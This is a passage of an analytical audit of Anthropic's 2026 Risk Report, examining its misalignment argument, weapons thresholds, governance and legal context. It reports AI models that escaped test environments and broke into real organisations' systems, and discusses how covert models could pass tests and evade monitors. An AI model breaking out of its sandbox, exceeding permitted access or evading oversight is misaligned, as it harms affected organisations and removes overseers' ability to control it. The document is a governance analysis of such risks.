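| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated R&D | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible; corrected in August to low | Low |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No reported change |

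The February levels come from the first published version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, says that automated R&D "stays at 'low'", but the February table lists it as "very low". The blogger may have used a later version, since in May METR (2026), which had also reviewed the February chapter on automated R&D, expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

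Anthropic expresses these levels in words rather than probabilities. In a long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, doubts that anyone has a strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium". Each level also has to cover what Anthropic calls marginal risk and absolute risk. Marginal risk is how much the company adds to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is how much there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. It matters that Anthropic addresses both, since a company could add little marginal risk simply because its competitors were just as dangerous.

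### How the misalignment argument works

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company has written for the model. It defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from such computations, after subtracting the harm that safeguards prevent.

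The company divides that total into three parts. Known misalignment consists of faults that it has reason to think exist. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, so testing ought to reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in situations narrow enough for testing to miss. For each part, the calculation is:

risk = chance that the fault exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

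With invented numbers, a 1 per cent chance of a fault and safeguards that prevent nine tenths of the harm would leave a thousandth of the harm as the expected risk. Anthropic's argument uses verbal estimates in place of such numbers. It makes eight claims, paraphrased here:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
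4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low, though Anthropic is less sure of this than of claim 3.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The company's threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered is low.

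Claims 2 to 4 are about how likely the faults are and how much harm they would do, while claims 5 and 6 are about the safeguards. Claim 1 supports most of the others, because a model that could plan harm without leaving a sign could also pass its tests and avoid its monitors. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 did.

Anthropic gives four reasons for claim 3. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment, a set of tests meant to reveal bad behaviour, each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and Anthropic's knowledge of how it trained these particular models provide weaker support. No single reason supports more than "unlikely", but together they are supposed to justify "very unlikely". That reasoning is sound if the reasons are largely independent. They may not be, because experience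 with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests of those models would have found a serious fault. A blind spot in the tests could therefore weaken both of the first two reasons.

Claim 5 rests partly on the argument that a model would have to work at a harmful plan for some time, and that somebody would probably notice at least once. Automated monitors check much of the record of Anthropic staff's use of the models, people review the most worrying cases, and other controls block some actions in advance. Mowshowitz accepts that near-term catastrophe is unlikely but finds this part of the argument less convincing. On claim 6, Mowshowitz points out that pervasive misalignment would be unknown only because everyone had missed it, so it is odd to expect safeguards to have dealt with it. Anthropic says only "somewhat likely", so the disagreement may be fairly small.

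Claim 7 matters more than its place near the end suggests, because Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" only if it could contribute to a priority pathway. An unknown fault that could cause a disaster through a pathway outside the eight listed would add nothing to the calculated risk, however likely it was. The total is therefore complete only if the list covers every pathway that matters. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but rejects the claim. He thinks that Anthropic's account of how it dealt with eight threats it chose itself is weak evidence about a threat nobody expected.

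### Why Anthropic raised the misalignment level

Anthropic based the new rating on more than the eight claims. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose "low" because of uncertainty following recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Senior people at the company argued on both sides.

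The disclosures probably include Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July. In each incident, one of Anthropic's Claude AI models reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old test records. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

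Raising the level was cautious, and the company could have left it alone. But if three break-ins can change the rating without changing any of the eight claims, the rating depends partly on a judgement that isn't stated in any of them. Mowshowitz also notices that one part of the risk is already rated "low" in claim 8, which makes it hard to see how the total could have been "very low".

### The arguments about research and weapons

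On automated R&D, Anthropic argues that its models can't yet replace its whole research staff and haven't doubled the pace of AI progress. One piece of evidence is a test made from solved technical problems from inside the company. Its most capable model found the root cause of 62.8 per cent of them, whereas Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would find it for about 85 per cent. Other tests have become too easy to measure further improvement, so the company is less confident of its conclusion than it was in February. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

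The two weapons arguments rely on different things. The argument about known kinds of weapon relies heavily on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because Anthropic judged in February that its best model had a high level of biological and chemical knowledge. Anthropic corrected the February level because it later discovered an eleven-month gap in those filters.

Anthropic's argument about new kinds of weapon relies on the limits of what its models can do. In February, Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet help a well-resourced team. By August, it accepted that its models might help such teams significantly, but argued that they could not replace the few experts on whom such a project would depend. The danger Anthropic describes has therefore grown, although nobody has reported a change in its level.

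### From separate levels to an overall conclusion

Low risk in each category doesn't by itself make the total risk acceptable. Somebody must also consider how the risks add up and decide what would justify accepting them. In February, Anthropic gave its justification in two sentences. It believed that the risk was low for each of its priority threat models, that continuing kept the company in a position to do a number of beneficial things, and that its work to date therefore passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

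The policy calls for the same kind of reasoning in every Risk Report, and the August edition again has a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier developer. So the argument has two stages. The first estimates risk, mostly with technical evidence, and the second weighs that risk against benefits. A reader could therefore accept every estimate and still reject the conclusion, like the farmer who accepted the adviser's yields.

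### Which models, which period and which harms

The August edition covers models that Anthropic has released and models that only its staff can use. Most of the misalignment analysis concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor that the company calls Model 2. Staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Including it widens the boundary, because an assessment of public products alone would omit the model with the most access to the company's own systems. However, The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests that precede a public release.

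The period the report covers ends on 15 July, a month before publication. Some delay is unavoidable because writing and checking 186 pages takes time, but Mowshowitz remarks that a month would have seemed short a year earlier and now seems long. The misalignment chapter covers present models and considers future ones only where present models might corrupt them. Mowshowitz would have liked projections for future models, but largely respects the choice because the document is already so long. The omission matters most to those deciding whether to train a stronger model, because they can't tell from an estimate for Model 2 how dangerous its successor would be.

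The policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says these aren't the only harms it cares about, and that its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society address others. It wants the policy to focus on the few measures that matter most against the dangers it ranks highest. This is a good reason for a separate document on catastrophe, but the word "low" then applies only to catastrophic risk, not to smaller harms.

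The report leaves out even some large harms. It has no separate threat model for attacks on computer systems. Mowshowitz understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but finds the omission odd in 2026. The break-ins make it odder still, because Anthropic used cybersecurity incidents as a reason to raise the level for misalignment. It evidently thought they were relevant to catastrophic risk, at least as a sign of how its models might behave elsewhere.

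Anthropic has also changed whether the boundary includes accidents. In February, the sabotage threat model included AI models that make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", as well as models with dangerous goals. According to Mowshowitz, the August version explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. The policy that took effect on 8 July still refers to sabotage that a model might carry out "either deliberately or inadvertently", so the Risk Report seems narrower here than the policy it falls under.

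Mowshowitz thinks this exclusion leaves out the kind of harm that OpenAI's models had just caused. He reads most of the damage in that episode as incidental, since the models were pursuing other ends when they corrupted part of OpenAI's training process. Anthropic could reply that an honest mistake is easier to catch because the model isn't trying to hide it, and that the eight claims are meant to address hidden aims. But a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time even if nobody hides it. Anthropic found out about the break-ins that happened during its own tests only when it went back through its records.

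### What other developers include

Every developer's framework leaves things out, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw their boundaries differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds the use of AI to manipulate people on a large scale. The table compares both with Anthropic's policy of July 2026.

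| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included, with radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No category of its own | Included | Included |
| Automated AI research | Included | Included, as AI self-improvement | Included |
| Misalignment | Included | Related dangers are research topics, not tracked categories | Included, with a more exploratory approach |
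| Large-scale manipulation | No category of its own | Dropped as a tracked category in 2025 | Included |

Developers change these documents often. Anthropic revised its policy four times between late February and early July 2026, so the comparison holds only for the versions named. In those versions, Anthropic's framework covers cyberattacks the most narrowly of the three and gives misalignment more prominence than OpenAI's does. None of the three frameworks is meant to address the ordinary harms of AI, such as a wrong answer about a medicine or the loss of a job.

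A list of categories names the dangers a company intends to watch, but outsiders need an argument that covers what the company found and why it considered the result good enough. Anthropic's Risk Report is the subject of this audit because it discloses enough to be questioned. The company states its claims, admits that some are weaker than others and discloses mistakes it could have kept private. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the whole series at first but now thinks it reveals a lot that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

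This openness could make the audit unfair. An auditor will find more gaps in 186 pages of reasoning than in a short statement that all is well, so finding many gaps doesn't mean Anthropic is less careful than a company that publishes less. The audit is also done from outside, using published documents, and nobody at Anthropic has had the chance to answer its questions.

The audit applies the twelve questions to the claim that, as of 15 July 2026, the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's AI models was low for each of the threat models the company treats as priorities, and that the benefits of its work justified continuing to develop and deploy the AI models. This one claim has to include both stages of the argument, because estimates of risk alone don't establish that anyone should accept the risk.

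## Who is served

Anthropic claims that the benefits of its work justify the risk, so it matters who receives those benefits and how the company has compared them with the risk. Ulrich's first three questions cover both points. The audit bases its "ought" answers on Anthropic's own stated aims, the kind of standard Reynolds used for the PRA pilot in Botswana. It also answers from the standpoint of Anthropic's critics and of an invented bystander who has never used Claude, owns no shares in the company and would suffer with everyone else in a catastrophe.

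### Who gains from the work, and who gains from the argument

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public good. According to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), its charter is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and one of its five goals is for everyone to share the benefits. Its ideal beneficiary is therefore everyone.

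The "is" answer is more specific. In February, Anthropic listed three kinds of benefit from being a frontier company: it can prioritize especially beneficial uses of AI, make safer practices practical, and inform the world about AI. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* includes examples of beneficial uses. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

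A partly different group gains when readers accept the safety argument. Customers can keep using models they have built into their businesses, staff can keep working, and investors can invest in the company. On 19 November, three months after the August edition, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic would have found those shares hard to sell if it had just concluded that its work wasn't worth the risk.

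Anthropic gains if readers accept the Risk Report's argument, whether or not it is correct, while the bystander gains only if it is correct and may be worse off with a mistaken reassurance than with none. None of this shows that Anthropic wrote the report for investors, and the company volunteered failures that might have put them off.

The difference is clearer with Model 2, which directly benefits Anthropic by speeding up its research. The public benefits later, if that research leads to safer or more useful products. The company's examples of doctors and aid workers therefore only weakly support running Model 2, although much of the misalignment chapter is about the risk of running it.

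### What the Risk Report is for

Anthropic has at least three purposes in publishing a Risk Report: informing the public, justifying the company's course and meeting a policy duty. When it announced the new policy in February, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy also obliges Anthropic to justify the risks it takes, on a schedule. These purposes usually go together, so places where they conflict help show which matters most.

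Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its weapons filters and published a correction to February's risk level, partly, according to The Next Web, to prompt other developers to check for similar gaps. If it had wanted only to justify itself, it could have kept quiet about the gap and left the risk level alone.

The timing favours justification. In February, Anthropic judged its development and deployment "to date", and the August edition also covers models that were already in use. By the time readers learn why the company thinks it was right to go ahead, it has already done so. The policy allows a negative answer, but Anthropic would then have to announce that it had already done something it shouldn't have, which few organisations volunteer to do.

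Critics want a document that outsiders can use to check the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. US Representative Greg Casar wanted more detail about the break-ins that occurred during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up letter, his office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and how close one model had come to obtaining funds.

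Anthropic might have good reasons, such as security, to withhold some of those answers. Still, Casar asked for answers to questions an outsider had chosen, whereas Anthropic chooses the questions in a Risk Report.

### What "low" measures

The obvious "is" answer to question 3 is that Anthropic succeeds if catastrophic risk is low. But "low" could describe a probability or an amount of expected harm, and these can give very different impressions of the same risk.

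In February, Anthropic said it was prioritising kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, half or more. Suppose, for illustration, that such a catastrophe would kill 800 million people and has a 2 per cent chance of happening anyway, which successful sabotage would raise to 3 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of successful sabotage would then add one chance in 10,000 of the catastrophe, or 80,000 expected deaths. The difficulty is that many people would call one chance in 10,000 low, but few would call 80,000 expected deaths low.

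For misalignment, Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, so a "low" rating doesn't mean misalignment is unlikely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rates the chance that known misalignment exists as "high", because people have already observed examples. The risk can still be low if that misalignment would do little catastrophic harm.

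Anthropic can reasonably defend rating risk in words rather than numbers, because nobody has good data on catastrophes that have never happened, and a figure such as 0.3 per cent would look more precise than the evidence allows. But outsiders can't check where one level ends and the next begins. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of "very low". A reviewer can reach that conclusion by showing that Anthropic's evidence is weak, but showing that the rating should have been "low" would require a boundary between "low" and "very low".

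### Absolute and marginal risk

The standard also depends on whose risk Anthropic counts. If other developers' models create a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe and Anthropic's models raise it to 2.1 per cent, Anthropic's marginal risk is 0.1 of a percentage point. The February edition defines absolute risk as the chance of a catastrophe if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, which in this example is 1 per cent. In the July policy, "absolute risk" can also mean the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards.

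In this example, Anthropic is safer than its rivals and adds little to the danger, yet a world full of companies like it would still have a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Another weakness of marginal risk is that twenty companies could each add 0.1 of a percentage point and call that small, while together they added about two points. Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic's decision to report both kinds of risk.

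In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels", whatever its competitors did. It gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its current policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

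In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's analysts thought honesty about constraints was, on balance, better than commitments a company wouldn't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic may have described its situation accurately, but the people who relied on the old promise still lost something.

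The new policy limits how far Anthropic can rely on marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk across the industry is high and proceeds partly because its own marginal share is small, it must compare itself with competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, analyse the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. The decision also requires approval at a higher level. These duties apply only if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be "high", a term with no published definition.

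### How Anthropic weighs the benefits

The audit takes the argument about benefits from the February edition, and the August edition may add to it. The February edition has more than 100 pages, and its section on benefits takes up about four of them. The overall risk assessment and the risk-benefit determination, which is the judgment of whether the benefits justify the risks, take up less than one page.

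Anthropic concludes that low risks and a continued position at the frontier pass its cost-benefit test. This may be a sound judgement, but it isn't a calculation, because Anthropic doesn't put the benefits and risks on a common scale. Between February and August, it raised its risk levels for misalignment and automated R&D and continued its work, without saying how much further the levels would have had to rise to change its conclusion.

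A second difficulty is that the most persuasive benefits may not depend on Anthropic. If a rival's model could have produced the same Ebola report in an hour, Anthropic added little by supplying Claude. Anyone who counts only the risk that a company adds should also count only the benefit it adds. The strongest case for Anthropic's marginal benefit is probably its safety research and its example to other developers, since a less cautious company in its place might have published no Risk Report.

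Being at the frontier could also do harm if a strong model from Anthropic pushes competitors to hurry. The company evidently saw the issue, because the February edition has about a page on "acceleration dynamics" just before the section on benefits. Mowshowitz suggests that one possible reason Anthropic kept Model 2 internal was a fear of speeding up others.

The form of the argument also makes the choice look starker than it is. A company can keep selling its existing models while delaying new ones, or continue research while releasing less. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause shows that "continue" and "give up our position" were not the only options, though it doesn't show that continuing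 in July was wrong, since much had changed by then. A fuller determination would compare several options.

The February determination treats Anthropic's staff, its investors and bystanders as one society. A test that adds up gains and losses this way can come out positive even when one group receives most of the gains and another bears the loss. Anthropic's staff and investors would also suffer in a global catastrophe, so they have a real reason to be careful. But unlike bystanders, they are paid for taking the risk, through salaries and shares. A patient in Burkina Faso might gain from better clinic records and lose from a pandemic that a poor health system couldn't handle.

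Something similar may have happened with unemployment. A commenter on the LessWrong post quotes a passage from the August edition in which Anthropic lists its economics research team, its data on how people use AI, and its ideas for policies on job loss. If the passage is part of the case for benefits, as it appears to be, Anthropic takes credit for studying job loss without weighing it against the benefits, because job loss isn't catastrophic as the policy defines the term.

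### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic's policy calls for stronger protections when a model reaches certain levels of ability, called thresholds. The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Since 26 May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to making them.

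The footnotes make the new wording fairly precise. To meet the threshold, a model must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes to do the whole job, from designing a weapon to releasing it, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a new model can still meet the threshold even if last year's model was nearly as helpful. Invented cases show what would count under each wording.

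| What the model does for the team | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts three years of work to one, but the team still needs a leading specialist | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Replaces the specialist in designing the weapon, but not in releasing it | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| Corrects mistakes in a method for which the team never needed a leading specialist | Probably counts | Doesn't count |
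| Does everything for which the team would have needed the specialist | Counts | Counts |

The line may have widened in one respect. The February edition described weapons whose damage would go "far beyond" that of COVID-19, whereas the current policy includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party record of changes to companies' terms, reports that Anthropic called it a clarification, not a substantive revision. There is a sensible case for the new wording, because almost any good scientific assistant might "significantly help" a team of biologists, and a threshold that every strong model crosses would no longer pick out the dangerous ones. Tight restrictions also harm people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable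 5's biology safeguards* points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that blocked every question about toxins would hinder such work.

But "clarification" is the wrong word, because the new wording changes the verdict on at least the first case in the table. It may also have changed the verdict on Anthropic's own models. In August, the company placed them below the new threshold while accepting that they might give significant uplift. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes uplift as how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. Significant uplift in this sense is very close to "significantly help", so the models might well have crossed the line under the old wording.

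Mowshowitz thinks substitution is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. Brent and McKelvey (2025) raise a deeper problem in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, though they wrote before the change. They dispute that tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by doing, is a dependable barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Building a bomb is very different from making a new virus, so the case can't settle the matter. But if they are right about weapons in general, a threshold built around scarce experts could miss teams that manage without one.

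Mowshowitz also objects to how developers change their rules. He accepts that a company should sometimes relax a rule that proved too strict, but wants companies to need a much stronger justification than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. He expects companies under pressure to release models to find reasons why a threshold shouldn't count. He thinks Anthropic's actual release decisions have seemed good so far, though.

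### The gap on each question

| Question | Is | Ought, by Anthropic's stated aims | Ought, by its critics or the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Users, researchers and the public gain from the work; the company, its investors and customers gain from acceptance of the argument | Humanity, with benefits that reach people everywhere | The people who carry the risk, ahead of those who profit from it |
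| Purpose | To inform the public, justify what Anthropic has already done, and meet a policy duty | To give the public "an honest accounting" | To answer outsiders' questions while the answers can still affect a decision |
| Measure of improvement | Risk levels without published definitions, set against a list of benefits | Benefits to the world that exceed the costs, without severe and irreversible harm | Limits fixed in advance that are hard to loosen |

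The gap on beneficiaries is mainly about how gains and losses are distributed. Anthropic's charter commits it to benefiting everyone, but readers can't tell from a total for society whether it has. Listing the main groups, with what each stands to gain and lose, would bring the determination closer to the company's own ideal. The bystander might want more than a list, but could at least see who bears the risk.

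On Ulrich's question about purpose, Anthropic comes closest to its stated aim when it publishes its own mistakes. The remaining gap is mostly timing, and Anthropic could narrow it by publishing the risk-benefit argument for an important model before staff begin to rely on that model. This would be awkward for a company that keeps some models secret, but Anthropic could instead show the argument to outsiders in confidence.

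The widest gap is in the measure of improvement. Anthropic wants benefits to outweigh downsides, but it hasn't said what result would show that they don't, and it reworded one threshold shortly before concluding that its models fell below it. It could easily fix part of this by stating, before the next edition, what level of risk would make it withdraw a model or stop using it internally. Critics might find that limit too generous, but they could then object to a specific limit.

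## Who decides

In the bypass example, the finance ministry set the measure of success while the transport authority controlled the money and the land. At Anthropic, the same two people propose the measure and judge whether the company has met it. They are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy behind the Risk Reports.

### Who approves a Risk Report

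Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues comment on it, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders to comment too. Amodei and the officer then approve the text. Under the July version of Anthropic's policy, they also make "the ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy next. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission, learn of the decision only after it is made.

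Changing the policy involves more people. Amodei and the officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. In May, Anthropic reworded the threshold for new kinds of weapon. If it followed this procedure, the two people who proposed the new wording also decided in August that the company's models fell below the threshold.

The officer's job includes interpreting the policy, approving decisions about models and handling reports that somebody has broken the rules. Anthropic saw that this could cause trouble, so staff can take a complaint to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the officer. But these channels are for reporting breaches, and an officer who reads an ambiguous threshold generously, in good faith, hasn't committed one.

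There is a good case for giving so much responsibility to two people. They can act quickly, they know the evidence, and everyone knows whom to blame, whereas members of a large committee could blame one another. Anthropic also lets at least 200 employees read the Risk Report without redactions, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading. All staff with regular clearance could read the full text until July, when Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely.

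Two people can't act as a check on their own judgement. The board could presumably replace a chief executive who insisted on a dangerous release, but the policy doesn't give it a vote on an ordinary Risk Report.

### What the Trust can do

Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its managers and investors when it announced on 9 July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the Trust. The trustees hold no shares in the company. Their most important power is to elect a majority of the board, but doing so is a slow way to stop a particular model.

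The Trust has a direct vote in one case. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. GovAI's summary of the February policy describes the condition more broadly, as a decision based partly on marginal risk. The difference matters because a company could rely partly on its rivals' behaviour and still say that this didn't play a major role. The policy doesn't name anyone to settle that question, so the decision probably falls to the officer who interprets the rest of the text.

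Since 29 April, the Trust has also been able to require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Otherwise, a full review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public text leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. By Anthropic's own assessment, no model had crossed that threshold as of July.

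The Next Web and Mowshowitz both noted that the Trust had not used its new power when the August edition appeared. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees should use it next time at the latest. They may have had good reasons to wait, since the power was less than four months old.

METR's reviews followed in October and November, but it isn't clear whether the Trust asked for either. The policy allows a requested review to be private, so outsiders might not find out. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. The company did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. Such a power matters even when unused, because readers can't tell whether a reviewer softened a sentence to avoid a veto.

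### The October share filing

Anthropic's filing to go public affects who will decide about later editions, though not who decided in July. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale. Buyers get one vote per share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that Amodei and six others belong to Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the vote.

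These seven are Anthropic's co-founders. They can outvote all other shareholders on almost everything except the board majority, which the Trust elects. Lichtenberg reports that the founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but shareholders can amend it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

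The structure protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to release a dangerous model sooner. Under pressure from such investors, it might never have held Model 2 back. But the structure also prevents investors who want more caution from forcing the founders to slow down. Amodei approves the Risk Report, helps propose the policy behind it, and belongs to the group that can outvote the public shareholders. The Trust is the main body inside this structure that could resist him, and its independence depends partly on the goodwill of the people it may need to resist.

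### What Anthropic controls

Anthropic decides how to train its models, who gets access to them, when to release them and which safeguards to use. In Ulrich's terms, these are its resources, and it can use them separately. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic didn't plan to release Model 2 but wasn't slowing development broadly.

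Training is the most disputed resource. In its follow-up letter, Casar's office pointed out that OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and asked whether Anthropic would do something similar until METR had finished an independent review of the break-ins. A developer can evidently delay a training run, but members of Congress can't force it to by writing a letter. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit.

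In other places the company had less control than it seemed to. The gap in its weapons filters involved about 50,000 people who worked through platforms that collect human feedback on the models. The Next Web reports that outside vendors vetted these workers, and many couldn't have screened out even a poorly resourced attacker. Separately, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models they weren't allowed to use, including one of Anthropic's most capable. The company contained the breach within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

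Anthropic could have set stricter rules for its vendors from the start. It had the power to control who used the unfiltered models but left that to other firms. An auditor should therefore list "access" as a resource only where somebody at Anthropic exercises that control.

### What it leaves to others

Customers make up a large part of Anthropic's decision environment, because Anthropic can train the model carefully but can't inspect every government ministry that uses it. In February, the company expected major governments and other frontier AI developers to use its best model, and admitted it knew less about outside use than about its own. Two of the eight misalignment pathways involve such organisations.

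Rivals matter even more to the argument. An appendix to the policy commits Anthropic to three responses:

- If it has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
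- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Here "highly capable" means past the threshold for automated research. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which case applies. Companies keep some of their best models private, as Anthropic did with Model 2, so the leading company may have no way to be sure it is ahead. The most demanding commitment could therefore go unused even when its conditions are met.

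Anthropic and its critics disagree about who controls the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. On this reading, Anthropic treats the overall pace as set by its rivals. Its critics reply that Anthropic sets its own pace and influences its rivals' pace by releasing strong models.

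Both views are partly right. Anthropic can stop only its own training run, so how much a pause would achieve depends on how far ahead the company is. Pausing alone gains it little time if its rivals are three months behind, but a lot if they are a year behind. To judge whether pace is a resource, a reader needs an estimate of that lead and the evidence for it.

Anthropic can also try to change the laws it has to obey, even though they are part of its environment. Amodei has said that the company played a key role in California's law on frontier AI and argued for a stronger version. Anthropic also sent Congress a draft bill.

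### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

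| | Main duties | Who enforces them | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations; a new state office oversees developers | No |
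| European Union | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

None of these laws requires a developer to show that the benefits of its work exceed the risks. That part of the Risk Report is voluntary, and so is the standard Anthropic applies.

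California's definition of catastrophe also differs from Anthropic's. Under SB 53, an incident of the kinds the law covers can be catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A chemical attack that killed 60 people could therefore meet California's definition but fall below the level of harm that the Risk Report mainly addresses. Anthropic handles such differences in separate compliance documents.

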